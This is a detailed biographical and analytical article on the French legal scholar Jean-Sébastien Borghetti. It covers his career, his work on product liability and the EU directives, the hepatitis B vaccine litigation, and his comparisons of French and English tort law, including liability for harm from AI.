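# Jean-Sébastien Borghetti: career and work on tort law, product liability and artificial intelligence

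## Education, university posts and field of work

Jean-Sébastien Borghetti (born 1975) is a French legal scholar who has held a chair in private law at Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas since 2009. His main subjects are contract law and tort law (the rules on compensation for harm outside contract), and he compares the French rules with those of other European countries. His doctoral thesis was on product liability, which is liability in damages for harm that products cause, and since 2017 he has also written about harm from artificial intelligence.

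A tort lawyer's views on AI matter because courts mostly use existing liability rules to decide who pays when an AI system injures someone. In medicine, for example, a patient usually has a contract with the doctor but not with the company behind the doctor's software. *Use of artificial intelligence by the doctor* (2026), a paper from a session of the French academy of surgery, says that under French law the doctor is therefore liable to the patient for a defect in the AI, because a contract binds only the people who made it. The paper is less definite about the doctor's own mistakes, and suggests that looking for them could lead lawyers to rethink the doctor's role.

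### Fault and strict liability

Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm, as distinct from criminal punishment. It includes liability for breach of contract and liability for harm outside contract, which French lawyers call delictual or extra-contractual liability.

If the handle comes off a kettle and the water scalds a guest's arm, the guest may miss two weeks' work. She did not buy the kettle and has no contract with the manufacturer, so she can make the manufacturer pay only under a rule that does not require a contract.

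Under a fault rule, she has to show that the manufacturer breached a duty to act, or not to act, in a certain way. Perhaps the factory skipped a test that would have exposed the weak joint, or kept selling the model after complaints. If she can prove something like that, the manufacturer pays. But if the factory tested every batch as carefully as anyone could ask and one bad handle still got through, there is no fault, and the friend bears her own loss. She may also lose because she has no way to find out what happened in the factory.

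Strict liability does not depend on fault, so an injured person does not need to show that the manufacturer was careless. The usual argument for it is that a manufacturer can buy insurance and spread the premium over the price of all its products, while the injured person would otherwise bear the whole loss alone. The usual objection is that it makes firms pay for accidents they could not have prevented.

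Under Council Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), which made producers in the European Community strictly liable for defective products, the friend still has to prove her injury, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect, taking all the circumstances into account. A handle that comes off in ordinary use is clearly a defect. If the friend had knocked over a sound kettle, she would get nothing from the manufacturer under either rule.

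France wrote the directive into its own law in 1998. The resulting rules are now articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code, and Kowalski (2026), reporting to the council of the Paris Bar, describes them as a regime of producer liability without fault. The European Union has since adopted a replacement, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive), in force since 8 December 2024. It adapts the rules to new technologies, including AI, as the member of parliament Sacha Houlié noted in a formal written question asking the French justice minister how the government meant to transpose it (*Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*). The choice between fault and strict liability matters a good deal for AI, since it is often hard to trace what an AI system did to a particular person's wrongdoing.

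### Training

According to his CV, *Jean-Sébastien Borghetti* (2023), Borghetti specialised in finance at HEC Paris, a leading French business school, from 1993 to 1996, while taking his first law degrees at the Jean Monnet Faculty of Université Paris 11. His finance training has had some influence on his teaching, which includes courses on the economic analysis of law and the assessment of damages in international arbitration.

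He then moved to Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne for a DEA, a one-year postgraduate diploma that at the time led to a doctorate, and came first in his year. He also won a Freshfields and *Financial Times* prize for the best business law student in Europe. After a year as an officer cadet in the French Navy, he returned to Paris 1, where he taught from 1998 to 2003 and worked on his doctorate from 1999 to 2004.

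The thesis, *La responsabilité du fait des produits. Étude de droit comparé*, is a comparative study of product liability. The examiners gave it their highest mark, with congratulations, and it won two prizes from the Chancellerie des universités de Paris, the André Isoré and the Lévy-Ullmann. The law publisher LGDJ published the 756-page book in 2004. It is the only book in Borghetti's *Liste des publications de Jean-Sébastien Borghetti* (2023) that he wrote alone. He edited the other three with colleagues.

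His supervisor, Geneviève Viney, also wrote the preface. She was a professor at Paris 1 from 1974 to 2006 and directed its private law research centre for six of those years, and she specialised in civil liability, insurance and the compensation of victims, according to Academia Europaea's *Geneviève Viney*. Her best-known work is a set of volumes on civil liability in the *Traité de droit civil*, a large treatise directed by Jacques Ghestin, with separate volumes on the conditions of liability, its effects, and the special regimes and liability insurance. She revised them with Patrice Jourdain and Suzanne Carval into her last years, and died in October 2023. The University of Bucharest (2018), in its brochure for an honorary degree, also credits her with a direct part in the French liability reforms of recent decades. Borghetti co-edited the 920-page volume of essays in her honour, published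 in 2008, and his own chapter is about which interests tort law protects and how far compensation should go.

The year after his doctorate, he came third in the *agrégation de droit privé*, a national competition for university chairs that is separate from the *agrégation* for schoolteachers. French universities have two grades of permanent academic, *maître de conférences* and professor, and in law the competition is the main way to become a professor. A decree of 6 June 1984 governs it, according to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Rapport du président du jury du concours droit privé et sciences criminelles* (2024).

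The *agrégation*, the national competition to recruit university professors, takes a long time. At the opening session of the 2025–2026 competition, on 16 May 2025, candidates heard that it would be a physical and nervous strain and that there were too few posts for all of them, according to the ministry's minutes (*Compte rendu de la séance d'ouverture du 16 mai 2025*, 2025). In the first test, they presented their qualifications and research to the jury. The ministry planned to post the results on 6 February 2026 and start the second test on 24 February (*Concours national d'agrégation pour le recrutement de professeurs des universités*, 2025).

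Borghetti's CV gives his rank but not the total. *Cécile Pérès* (Pérès, 2026), a colleague's CV, lists her as fourth of 28 in the same 2005 competition. She had also written her thesis under Viney, so two of Viney's students ranked next to each other near the top of the list. Borghetti also passed the French bar examination.

### Posts in France and work abroad

Borghetti held his first chair at the Université de Nantes, from 2005 to 2009. During the last of those years he also taught at Sciences Po in Paris, a post listed only in his French CV. In 2009 he moved to Paris-Panthéon-Assas (Paris 2), where he has stayed.

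Much of his administrative work at Assas has been with German-speaking universities. From 2009 to 2019 he directed BerMüPa (Berlin, Munich, Paris), a double master's degree that Assas runs with the Humboldt University and the Ludwig Maximilian University. Since 2019 he has co-directed a double master's degree with the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. He also founded and co-directs a master's degree in contractual engineering (the design and drafting of contracts). His two CVs give different starting years for it, 2021 and 2022.

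Borghetti speaks English and German fluently and reads Italian well. He has taught French contract and tort law in French, English and German, and English contract and tort law in English. This experience is useful in comparative law because fault and damage do not mean quite the same thing in each legal system, and teaching French rules in German soon exposes problems with the translation.

The stays abroad follow the same pattern:

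| Place | Years | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law, Hamburg | 2009 | Six-month research sabbatical |
| University of Würzburg | 2013, 2016, 2018, 2021 | Visiting professor |
| Catholic University of Leuven | 2017, 2018 | Visiting professor |
| Institute of European and Comparative Law, Oxford | 2018, 2023 | Paris visiting fellow |
| Wake Forest University, United States | 2019 | Visiting professor |

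Borghetti held his second Oxford fellowship in May 2023 and stayed at the Maison Française d'Oxford, a French research centre in the city. In 2018 he had organised a colloquium there on French civil liability with the Oxford law professor Simon Whittaker, which led to a book the following year.

He sits on the board of the European Centre of Tort and Insurance Law, a research institute in Vienna, and belongs to the European Group on Tort Law, a group of scholars that has drafted common principles of tort law. He is also a fellow of the European Law Institute (ELI), whose jurists draft model laws and comment on European Union proposals, and a member of the International Academy of Comparative Law and its German counterpart, the Gesellschaft für Rechtsvergleichung. He serves on the scientific committee of the *Revue des contrats* and is a corresponding editor of the *Zeitschrift für europäisches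 Privatrecht*, a German journal of European private law. He has also advised public bodies as a member of French working groups on law reform and of a European Union expert group on liability and new technologies.

### Arbitration and expert evidence

Alongside his university post, Borghetti has a private practice in which he gives legal opinions and sits as an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties to a dispute appoint instead of going to court. He arbitrates both under the rules of arbitration institutions and in tribunals that the parties set up for a single case. He has also taught contract law to arbitration lawyers for several years, according to Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas' short profile, *Jean-Sébastien Borghetti*.

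He also acts as an expert on French law before foreign courts, including the High Court of England and Wales and several courts in the United States. English courts treat foreign law as a fact, which a party normally has to plead and prove through an expert. *Lombard North Central PLC v Airbus Helicopters SAS* (Cockerill, 2021) illustrates this work, although Borghetti had no part in the case. The claimants had bought a helicopter second-hand and alleged a hidden defect in the design of its gearbox after another helicopter of the same type crashed off Norway, killing thirteen people. Part of the claim depended on when a five-year time limit under French law began to run. Airbus and the claimants each appointed a French jurist, and both jurists gave evidence by video link through an interpreter.

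An expert on foreign law tells the judge what the statute means and how that country's courts would probably apply it. If the two experts disagree, the judge has to look at the French sources and decide between their views. One side argued that its expert was better qualified because he was a full professor, but Cockerill rejected this because the other expert's experience as a judge also counted.

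This practice is relevant to reading Borghetti's academic work. It suggests that litigants and their lawyers trust his account of French law, and it has made him explain that law to judges who start from quite different assumptions. But clients ordinarily pay for such opinions, and a lawyer who regularly advises one kind of client may come to see a rule from that client's side. Borghetti's CV lists no clients or cases, so it doesn't show whether he has advised manufacturers, insurers or technology companies, and it provides no grounds for accusing him of bias.

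### Publications and recent activity

By October 2023 Borghetti had published 44 journal articles in French and 24 in other languages, as well as many book chapters. They deal with contract reform, loss of a chance, environmental harm, traffic accidents, and the long French litigation over the hepatitis B vaccine and multiple sclerosis-type diseases. AI is a small part of this work. None of the French articles has it in the title, and only two of the others do. The earliest item on the subject is a chapter on accidents caused by autonomous AI, from a colloquium at Assas in April 2017. He came to AI as a liability specialist who had already published extensively on products and accidents, not from computer science or technology law.

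He has held the same chair since then, but he has at least one role that is not on his 2023 CV. The CISG Advisory Council now lists him among its *Council Members*. The council is a private group of scholars that publishes opinions on how to interpret the United Nations convention on contracts for the international sale of goods (CISG). In 2025 he returned to AI with *Responsabilité civile et intelligence artificielle*, a twelve-page article in the *Revue internationale de droit comparé* that gives a French view of civil liability and AI.

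On 12 June 2026 he was one of four scientific directors of a new conference on French civil liability at Paris 1, with Laurent Bloch, Jonas Knetsch and Stéphanie Porchy-Simon. The programme, Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Journées françaises de la responsabilité civile* (2026), included academics, an advocate general of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, and a representative of the French insurers' federation. The advocate general spoke on what judges and legislators should each do in this field, and the insurers' representative spoke on emerging risks.

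## Defective products: the thesis and the criticism of European law

Borghetti still draws on his 2004 thesis, *La Responsabilité du fait des produits*, and his later citations of it show its main claims. In *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously*, Borghetti (2023) cites it for the history of the subject. Product liability became a separate legal topic in most of Europe only in the 1960s, as consumer goods and the accidents they caused multiplied. American law was moving from fault to strict liability, and Europeans learned of this mostly through German scholars. By 1985, national rules in Europe had already converged a good deal. He also cites the thesis to show that the European Economic Community arguably had no power to pass the 1985 Directive, because its treaty did not yet mention consumer protection, though nobody ever challenged the Directive in court on that ground.

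About fifty pages of the book cover theories that might justify strict liability for products. The leading one is that a defective product creates an abnormal risk, and the business that created the risk should bear its cost. Borghetti still finds this fairly convincing, but he has since argued that the Directive rarely makes businesses bear that cost.

### The 1985 Directive step by step

The first draft of the directive dates from 1976, after the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug taken by pregnant women caused severe birth defects. Governments took nearly another decade to agree, because some were reluctant to give up fault as the basis of liability and feared the effect on their industries.

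The Directive covers electricity and any movable item, even one built into another item or a building. The producer is the manufacturer of the finished product, a component or a raw material. A company that puts its name or trademark on the product also counts as a producer, and in 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the name alone is enough. Whoever imports the product into the Union is liable too. A shop is liable only if the producer or importer cannot be identified and the shop fails to name them, or its own supplier, within a reasonable time.

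A claimant who proves damage, defect and causation can recover compensation for death and bodily injury, and for damage above €500 to property that the victim used mainly for private purposes. The rules do not cover damage to business property or to the defective product itself.

The producer then has six specific defences, and can also argue that the victim was partly at fault. The most disputed is the development risk defence, which lets the producer escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when it put the product into circulation. Margaret Thatcher's government insisted on this defence, and the compromise allowed member states to opt out of it.

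Claimants must sue within three years of the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. They must also sue within ten years of the day the producer put the individual item into circulation, so someone who falls ill in the twelfth year has no claim under the Directive.

Member states could not give victims more protection than these rules did, except where the Directive allowed it. In 2002 the Court found that France and Greece had protected claimants too much, and Denmark lost on a similar point a few years later. France had to abandon its rule that professional suppliers were strictly liable for unsafe products, much as producers were.

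### Defect and fault

The Directive's test of defect, the safety that a person is entitled to expect, strongly resembles the American "consumer expectations" test, which appears in a comment to the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law from 1965. By 1985, when the Directive was adopted, American courts and lawyers had largely turned away from that test for defects of design and instruction because it gave judges little to work with. People expect a bottle not to explode, but few have any definite expectation of how a fuel tank should hold up in a collision at 80 kilometres an hour. Borghetti, following the American scholar George Priest, calls the timing ironic and concludes that the Directive was already out of date, at least from an American point of view.

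He also agrees with the tort scholar Jane Stapleton that the definition is circular. To identify a defect, a judge has to ask what safety people may expect, which is the question the definition should have answered. But he would keep the definition, because any definition that covers every product will be open-ended, and a new one would start years of argument about whether the law had changed.

His more important objection is that liability for a defect is often not very strict. If one kettle left the factory with a badly fixed handle, the scalded guest can compare it with its intended design and show the difference. This is a manufacturing defect, and she doesn't need to discuss anyone's conduct. If every kettle of that model has the same weak joint, she has no sound kettle to compare it with and must show that the design should have been better. This normally means showing that someone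 failed to take reasonable care. The same goes for a kettle sold without a necessary warning.

Liability under the Directive still differs from ordinary fault liability, because the defendant need not be the person who was careless. A manufacturer is liable for a component that another firm designed badly, and an importer for a design it had no part in. But a claimant who can prove a design defect can often prove fault as well, and may then sue under national law instead. On Borghetti's account, the Directive is worth using only if its other rules are better for the claimant, and sometimes they are not, because it allows so many defences.

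### The hepatitis B vaccine cases

Proof is hardest when scientists do not know whether the product can cause the illness. After a mass vaccination campaign against hepatitis B in France in the 1990s, people who had developed multiple sclerosis or similar diseases sued the vaccine manufacturers. Medical research had neither established a link nor ruled one out.

One claimant had three injections in 1998 and 1999, and his symptoms began in August 1999. He later died, and his family continued the case. In *N.W. and Others v Sanofi Pasteur MSD* (C-621/15), decided on 21 June 2017, the Court of Justice held that a national court may infer both defect and causation from circumstantial evidence if the evidence is serious, specific and consistent. Such evidence might include a short interval between the injection and the first symptoms, no personal or family history of the disease, and a significant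 number of similar reported cases. But a national court may not treat a fixed list of facts as automatic proof, because that would relieve the victim of the burden of proof that the Directive imposes.

The ruling leaves a difficulty in proving defect. A short interval between vaccination and illness may suggest that the vaccine caused it, but does not show whether the vaccine was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A vaccine that protects millions and very rarely harms someone could cause an illness without being defective.

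Borghetti lists studies of this litigation from 2015, 2016 and 2018. The titles of the two in English both raise the question of whether the French courts were "breaking through scientific uncertainty". In his 2023 article he criticises the decision to put medicines under the same general regime as other products. He sees good reasons to give them their own rules, as Germany did in 1976, or even a no-fault compensation scheme like those in Scandinavia. He thinks that presuming a defect whenever a product causes harm may suit some products but is too radical for all of them. He also notes that French court cases on medicines concern very few products, which earlier decisions had already recognised as defective. The first claimants against a new medicine therefore have by far the hardest task.

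The replacement law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), helps claimants with proof. If scientific or technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, a court must presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut the presumption. Borghetti thought that the draft's rules on evidence went in the right direction. In a case like the hepatitis B one, though, the parties would still argue about what counts as "likely".

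### The case against the Directive

In the 2023 article, Borghetti asks whether the Directive could ever have achieved its official aims of a common market and consumer protection.

He argues that a common market does not need a single product liability law. European rules on conflicts of law normally apply the law of the country where the victim lives, where the product is sold or where the damage occurs. German and Italian manufacturers selling in France are therefore subject to the same French rules. Differences between national laws could still affect costs, but he sees no evidence that they did. Some studies put the cost of product liability insurance in the 1980s below 1% of sales, a figure he admits is old. The Directive also does not cover damage to business property or how a firm that has paid a victim can recover the money from another firm.

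That is a good argument against the Directive's original justification, but it rests partly on missing evidence, since Borghetti himself says that nobody seems to have measured the Directive's effect on the market. Tulibacka (2025), in *European Union Product Liability Law and its (Uncertain) Future*, gives a newer argument for common rules, which is that European law now allows representative actions on behalf of groups of consumers, and differences between national rules would encourage claimants to choose the court that suits them best.

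Consumer protection can mean preventing accidents or making compensation easier, and Borghetti doubts that the Directive does much to prevent accidents. In economic theory, a rational firm spends €5 to avoid €8 of expected harm but refuses to spend €10, whether or not its liability depends on fault. Real firms don't always behave so rationally, but Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's review of American studies found no noticeable effect of product liability on accident rates. Borghetti adds that France's 1985 law imposing strict liability for road accidents apparently did little to reduce them, while speed cameras and checks later reduced them a great deal. He concludes that safety rules and inspections are the way to make products safer.

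This leaves compensation, where he argues that hardly anyone claims. A 2018 evaluation for the European Commission found 547 court cases across the member states from 2000 to 2016, or about 32 a year. The people it consulted suggested that 32% of claims end in court, which would mean 1,709 claims over the period. Borghetti gives this as 95 a year, but over 17 years it is about 100.

He compares the number of these claims with a guess at the number of accidents caused by defects. American authorities estimated nearly 13 million product-related injuries in 2022. Borghetti assumes that one in ten was due to a defect and that Europeans suffer such injuries at the same rate, which gives more than 1.5 million a year in the European Union. He says this figure has no scientific value. He then uses a lower round number, one million, and calculates one claim for every 10,526 accidents, though the corrected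 division gives about one in 10,000.

The number of claims is at least as doubtful as the number of accidents. The evaluators used incomplete databases and, for France, left out first-instance judgments. Borghetti's own search found 92 French appeal judgments in 2022 that mentioned the rules, from which he estimates about 600 new cases a year in France alone, compared with the 32 a year the evaluators found for the whole Union. He also doubts that 32% of claims reach judgment, since in England and Wales the share may be only around 1%. At 1%, the 547 cases would represent some 54,700 claims, or about one for every 310 accidents, so the true rate could easily be thirty times what he calculates.

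His conclusion holds even with that correction, because one in 310 is still very low. He compares it with French road accidents, where he finds nearly one civil claim for every ten accidents with injuries. The comparison is rough because the road accidents are recorded, while the number of product accidents is a guess. His figures on cross-border cases do not depend on that guess. Of the 547 cases, only 21 were against a defendant from another member state and four against one from outside the Union. A manufacturer that sells directly into another country therefore faces little risk of being sued under the Directive, which is odd for a law meant to create a common market.

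The Commission nevertheless concluded that the Directive was working well. It relied on a survey in which 527 of the 657 respondents were businesses, their associations or insurers' associations. Borghetti thinks that repeal might be the best option, but that no European politician could risk being seen to abandon consumers. He therefore proposes ways to improve the Directive instead.

### His remedies and the 2024 Directive

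In 2022, Borghetti was co-reporter of the ELI's draft of a revised directive. The proposals in his 2023 article go well beyond the Commission's draft. The 2024 Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, adopts few of them.

Borghetti would let victims sue the supplier, meaning the shop that sold the product, in every case, even if the manufacturer is known. People remember where they bought something, the shop is usually in their own country, and it can recover the money from the manufacturer. The usual objection is that a shop cannot inspect what it sells. Borghetti answers that importers often can't either, and they are already liable. When the Court of Justice ruled against France in 2002, it objected that suing the shop first leads to two lawsuits instead of one. He accepts this drawback because in cross-border cases, victims who can't sue the shop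 usually don't sue at all.

The 2024 Directive still makes the shop liable only as a last resort. If a kettle made in Poland injures someone in Lyon, the French shop can avoid liability by naming the Polish manufacturer within a month of being asked. The victim then has to bring a cross-border claim, which almost nobody does.

Borghetti would make online marketplaces liable on the same terms as shops. He relies on two Californian decisions, *Bolger* (2020) and *Loomis* (2021), in which judges held that Amazon could be strictly liable for defective goods sold by others on its site. A marketplace is easy to contact, can demand safety documents from sellers and can remove a dangerous product.

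The argument is in slight tension with his view that liability hardly changes how firms behave. It may be easier to defend for marketplaces, which receive many complaints about the same product and can stop selling it at little cost. But if so, deterrence depends on who is liable, and he would need to qualify his general scepticism about it.

Under the 2024 Directive, a marketplace is liable only as a fallback, like a shop, and only if it led an average consumer to believe that it, or someone under its control, was supplying the product. When this condition appeared in the draft, Borghetti wrote that platforms could easily avoid meeting it by making clear that they are not the seller. The new law does help when a marketplace also stores and dispatches the goods. The marketplace can then be liable as a "fulfilment service provider" if the manufacturer is outside the Union and has no importer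 or authorised representative inside it. That covers many direct sales from China, but not the Polish kettle.

Borghetti would abolish the development risk defence. He knows of only one judgment, from May 2021, in which the Cour de cassation allowed a producer to escape liability this way, and he finds no significant number of such judgments elsewhere in the Union. Yet French defendants often raise the defence, which causes delay and expense. He doesn't believe that abolishing it would discourage producers from developing new products, because the risk is too remote to affect that decision.

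The rarity of the defence is a less decisive argument than he suggests. If producers almost never win on it, abolishing it would change few judgments, though it would shorten cases and keep claimants from giving up. The 2024 Directive keeps the defence but narrows it for some products. For those products, the defect must also have been undiscoverable while the product remained within the manufacturer's control, which can continue after the sale, for instance through software updates.

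**The long-stop period.** If only one of the two changes can be made, he would abolish the long-stop for bodily injury. Some medicines do harm that appears decades later, and a ten-year limit then gives the producer immunity. He disputes that insurers need a fixed end date, arguing that France had no such periods until recently and its producers could still buy insurance. He also relied on *Howald Moor v Switzerland* (2014), in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to a fair trial because a ten-year limit had expired before the victim could have known of the disease. He had no doubt that the Directive's long-stop could lead to the same violation.

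The Court of Justice has since ruled on the point in *LF v Sanofi Pasteur*. *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD* (Dilworth, 2026) sets out the facts. LF received a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and polio in March 2003 and reported symptoms from 2004. Tests in 2008 showed macrophagic myofasciitis, a muscle condition, with traces of an aluminium compound. In 2016 an expert procedure concluded that a causal link with the vaccine could not be established. She did not sue until June 2020.

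Advocate General Medina, who advised the Court before it ruled, sided with the claimant on the time limits. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Liability for Vaccines* (2025), Medina considered an unconditional ten-year limit contrary to the Charter of Fundamental Rights where an injury gradually worsens, and thought time should start to run only once the victim's condition had stabilised.

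The judges disagreed on 26 March 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), they upheld the ten-year period and ruled that the three-year period starts when the victim knows of the damage, the defect and the producer, even if the illness is still developing. They reasoned that a person with a progressive illness will probably learn of the damage within ten years and can stop that period running by suing. They therefore held that *Howald Moor* did not help her.

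The ruling is a setback for Borghetti's position, but it doesn't settle his main example. LF's illness appeared early and then grew worse, whereas Borghetti was chiefly concerned with people who have no symptoms, or no way of linking their symptoms to a product, until the ten years are over. The Court's reasoning applies poorly to them.

The 2024 Directive does more for those people by extending the usual ten years to 25 where a latent injury prevented the victim from suing in time. The draft that Borghetti criticised allowed 15. Tulibacka defends the long-stop as a basic part of the balance between consumers and business, but concedes that even 25 years may sometimes be too short. She would rather lengthen the period again for some conditions than abandon it. The law firm Linklaters also welcomes the ruling, in *CJEU clarifies time limits under the EU Product Liability Directive*, on grounds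 of legal certainty and insurance.

LF did win on one question. The Court allowed victims to bring an ordinary fault claim alongside the Directive, for example when a manufacturer kept selling a product it knew to be defective. Tulibacka had argued before the judgment that a failure to monitor a product cannot be separated from the product's lack of safety, so such claims would let national law in indirectly. Borghetti also considers defect and fault closely related, but he had read the Directive as allowing fault claims, and the Court agreed. French law gives victims longer to bring fault claims, so LF's remaining chance of compensation lies in the rules that the Directive was supposed to improve on.

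## The French Civil Code: comparison with English law and plans for reform

In France, a fault claim like the one LF can still bring rests on article 1240 of the Civil Code, under which anyone whose fault causes harm to another must repair it. The provision dates from 1804 and was numbered 1382 until 2016. It does not list protected interests, so a broken leg and a lost contract both count as harm.

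Unlike the French Civil Code, English law has no general rule of liability for fault. It has separate torts, such as negligence, trespass, defamation and deceit, each with its own conditions. Herbots draws the same contrast in *Les principes de droit de la responsabilité civile européenne* and is sceptical about drafting a code of torts. Much of Borghetti's comparative work examines the consequences of this difference.

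### A cut cable in France and England

Suppose a contractor digging up a street carelessly cuts the electricity company's cable. A nearby bakery has to close for the day and loses €3,000 in profit. Its ovens and stock are undamaged, so the loss is purely financial, which English lawyers call pure economic loss.

In a French court, the bakery must prove fault, loss and a causal link. The careless digging is the fault, the accounts show the loss, and the power cut caused it, so the contractor must pay €3,000. The Cour de cassation reached a similar result in 1970, after a bulldozer broke a gas pipe and a factory had to stop work.

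In England the bakery would sue in negligence and would first have to show that the contractor owed it a duty of care covering this kind of loss, which it would normally fail to do. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors had cut the cable to a steelworks. The Court of Appeal awarded £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but refused £1,767 for metal that the works could have melted during the rest of the power cut. On that reasoning, the bakery could claim for a ruined batch of dough and the profit on that batch, but not for bread it never started making.

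English judges fear that one careless act by a contractor could close a hundred businesses and leave him with a bill out of all proportion to the mistake. French courts have the same worry, but they may deal with it by finding the causal link too indirect or by holding that the defendant's fault did not concern the claimant. In June 2018 the Cour de cassation rejected a claim by a man who had lost a football bet because of an offside goal. It held that a player is liable to bettors only if he deliberately interferes with the element of chance. Borghetti's commentary on the decision has "the relativity of civil fault" in its title. An English judge would probably have reached the same result by denying a duty of care.

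### Ranking protected interests

Borghetti proposed a more open way to set these limits in 2008, in his chapter for the volume in Viney's honour. English and Spanish versions followed in 2014. In *Los intereses tutelables y la dimensión de los perjuicios reparables*, he argues that not every grievance is a loss in law, and that the law need not compensate every loss.

Borghetti begins with the drafters of the Code. Tarrible, who spoke for the text in the legislature, said it covered everything from homicide to the slightest wound and from the burning of a building to the collapse of a flimsy one. All these examples are injuries to bodies or property. The drafters could not have foreseen claims for invasion of privacy or damage to the environment, so he does not read their silence as a decision to treat all interests alike.

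He then distinguishes harm (*dommage*) from loss (*préjudice*). Harm is a fact, such as a broken leg, while loss is a legal concept that covers the consequences of harm that the law recognises. French judges sometimes treat loss this way already. In 1995 the Cour de cassation held that a person in a vegetative state is entitled to compensation for every kind of loss, including mental suffering, even if the person feels none.

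Borghetti defines loss as injury to a legitimate, legally protected interest. The owner of pirated goods has no claim if someone accidentally destroys them, because the law forbids the profit they would have brought. A passenger without a ticket who is hurt in a derailment has a claim, because an interest in one's own health is lawful. The definition has a bad reputation because judges in the mid-twentieth century used it to reject claims by women whose unmarried partners had died. Borghetti answers that social morality has changed. He would also presume that an interest is legitimate unless the defendant or the judge shows otherwise.

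That definition excludes very few claims, so he also ranks interests by importance. Bodily integrity comes first, tangible property second, and honour and privacy, which have their own rules in French law, third. All other intangible interests, including family affection and the bakery's profits, come last, and he would restrict compensation for this last group.

One of his reasons for this is that there is a physical limit to the damage a body or a building can suffer, but no limit to the number of intangible interests people can think of. Another is that judges have no good way to value grief or envy. He also makes an economic argument that compensating lost profits lets a business keep what it gains by chance and make others pay for what it loses. In the cable case, if the closed bakery's customers go to a rival, the rival keeps the extra profit, while the closed bakery can recover its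 loss from the contractor.

He also warns about where French law may be heading. In the *Perruche* case of 2000, the Cour de cassation let a child claim compensation for being born disabled, after a medical misdiagnosis during his mother's pregnancy. Parliament reversed the rule in 2002. In 2005 a court in Reims compensated someone for the birth of a disabled sister. Borghetti asks what would prevent a claim over a healthy brother whose birth reduced the claimant's inheritance. The example is rather far-fetched, and judges could reject such a claim by denying causation. Borghetti admits that they do this, but finds it hypocritical and thinks it won't work when the causal link is obvious.

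The economic part of the argument is the weakest. Borghetti fears that too much liability discourages useful activities, but he concedes that no French study had measured the effects of these rules. A written ranking would also have a drawback. According to *The scope of protection by tort law, liberal rights, pure economic loss* (2022), a list like the one in the German Civil Code makes results easier to predict but gives less flexibility than leaving the question to judges, as France does.

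He was not alone in France. Boris Starck had proposed treating bodily and material harm differently from moral and economic harm in a 1947 thesis. Borghetti describes Viney as one of the somewhat left-wing professors who helped widen compensation, but he also quotes her view that civil liability was never meant to repair every imaginable harm.

### Liability for things

The Code of 1804 also mentions liability for things in one's keeping, in what is now article 1242. The drafters probably meant those words only to introduce the rules on animals and collapsing buildings. In 1896, after a boiler explosion on a steam tug killed a mechanic, the Cour de cassation treated the words as a separate rule of liability. In 1930 it applied the rule to a lorry that had run over a girl, and held that the keeper could not escape liability by proving he was not at fault. *Scientific Innovations in French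 Liability Law* lists the risks created by new technology as one cause of the biggest changes in French liability law since the late nineteenth century.

The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. If a moving thing hits someone, the court presumes that it caused the injury. If the thing was still, the victim must show that it was abnormal in some way, for example that a floor was unusually slippery. The results are sometimes odd. A cyclist who knocks down a pedestrian is liable without fault, as keeper of the bicycle, while a jogger who does the same is liable only for fault.

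In the title of a forty-page article published in 2010, Borghetti called liability for things a regime that has had its day. History supports this view, because Parliament had already passed special laws for most of the accidents that had led judges to develop the rule: work accidents in 1898, road accidents in 1985 and accidents caused by defective products in 1998. In July 2018 the Cour de cassation held that a victim who complains of a product's defect cannot use liability for things against the producer. Borghetti titled his note on that decision "Products: 1 – Things: 0", in the style of a football score.

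Abolishing the general rule would still hurt people whom no special law covers. A pedestrian injured by a cyclist, for example, would have to prove that the cyclist was careless, although household insurance often covers this kind of accident cheaply. A general rule also applies to new kinds of things before Parliament deals with them, and lawyers now ask whether it could cover AI. Borghetti and Philippe Brun, another specialist in civil liability, debated the matter in a 2014 book of dialogues about Louis Josserand, an early champion of liability based on risk. They do agree that the legal system has to decide which effects count as a loss.

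### The book with Simon Whittaker

Borghetti and Whittaker edited *French Civil Liability in Comparative Perspective* (2019) after their Oxford colloquium. Its 22 essays examine the French government's 2017 plan to rewrite the law of civil liability. The Oxford Law Faculty (2019) describes the contributors as French lawyers and comparative lawyers working on French and other civil law systems.

The editors' closing chapter, "Principles of Liability or a Law of Torts?", compares the usual description of French law with what happens in practice. According to the summary by Infantino (2021), in *J-S Borghetti/S Whittaker (eds), French Civil Liability in Comparative Perspective*, French law protects all lawful interests equally in theory but gives priority to bodily injury in practice. Textbooks present fault and liability for things as the two pillars of the whole subject, though both apply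 less widely than that suggests. The gravity of the fault or the harm is officially irrelevant, but judges seem, from their decisions, to impose liability more readily when either is serious. Borghetti and Whittaker relate this to a habit of grouping different things under one concept, which they call "a wider intellectual trait of French civil lawyers".

If they are right, French law is closer to English law than article 1240 suggests. This strengthens the case for Borghetti's 2008 proposal, since a written ranking would largely describe what judges already do, but it also makes the proposal less urgent, because judges have managed without one.

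The idea of a general principle is fairly recent. Infantino explains that nineteenth-century lawyers read articles 1382 and 1383 as a pair inherited from Roman law, one covering deliberate wrongs and the other careless ones. Lawyers began to treat them as a single foundation for tort law only in the first half of the twentieth century. In 2020, Borghetti returned to this history with a "requiem" for article 1382, which he presented as a misunderstood provision.

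### Contract and tort

Article 1240 is so broad that it could easily displace contract law. If a builder worked carelessly, the customer could avoid a clause capping damages by suing in tort. French judges prevent this with the rule of *non-cumul*, under which a party to a contract can't sue the other party in tort for a breach of it. English judges generally let the claimant choose between contract and tort.

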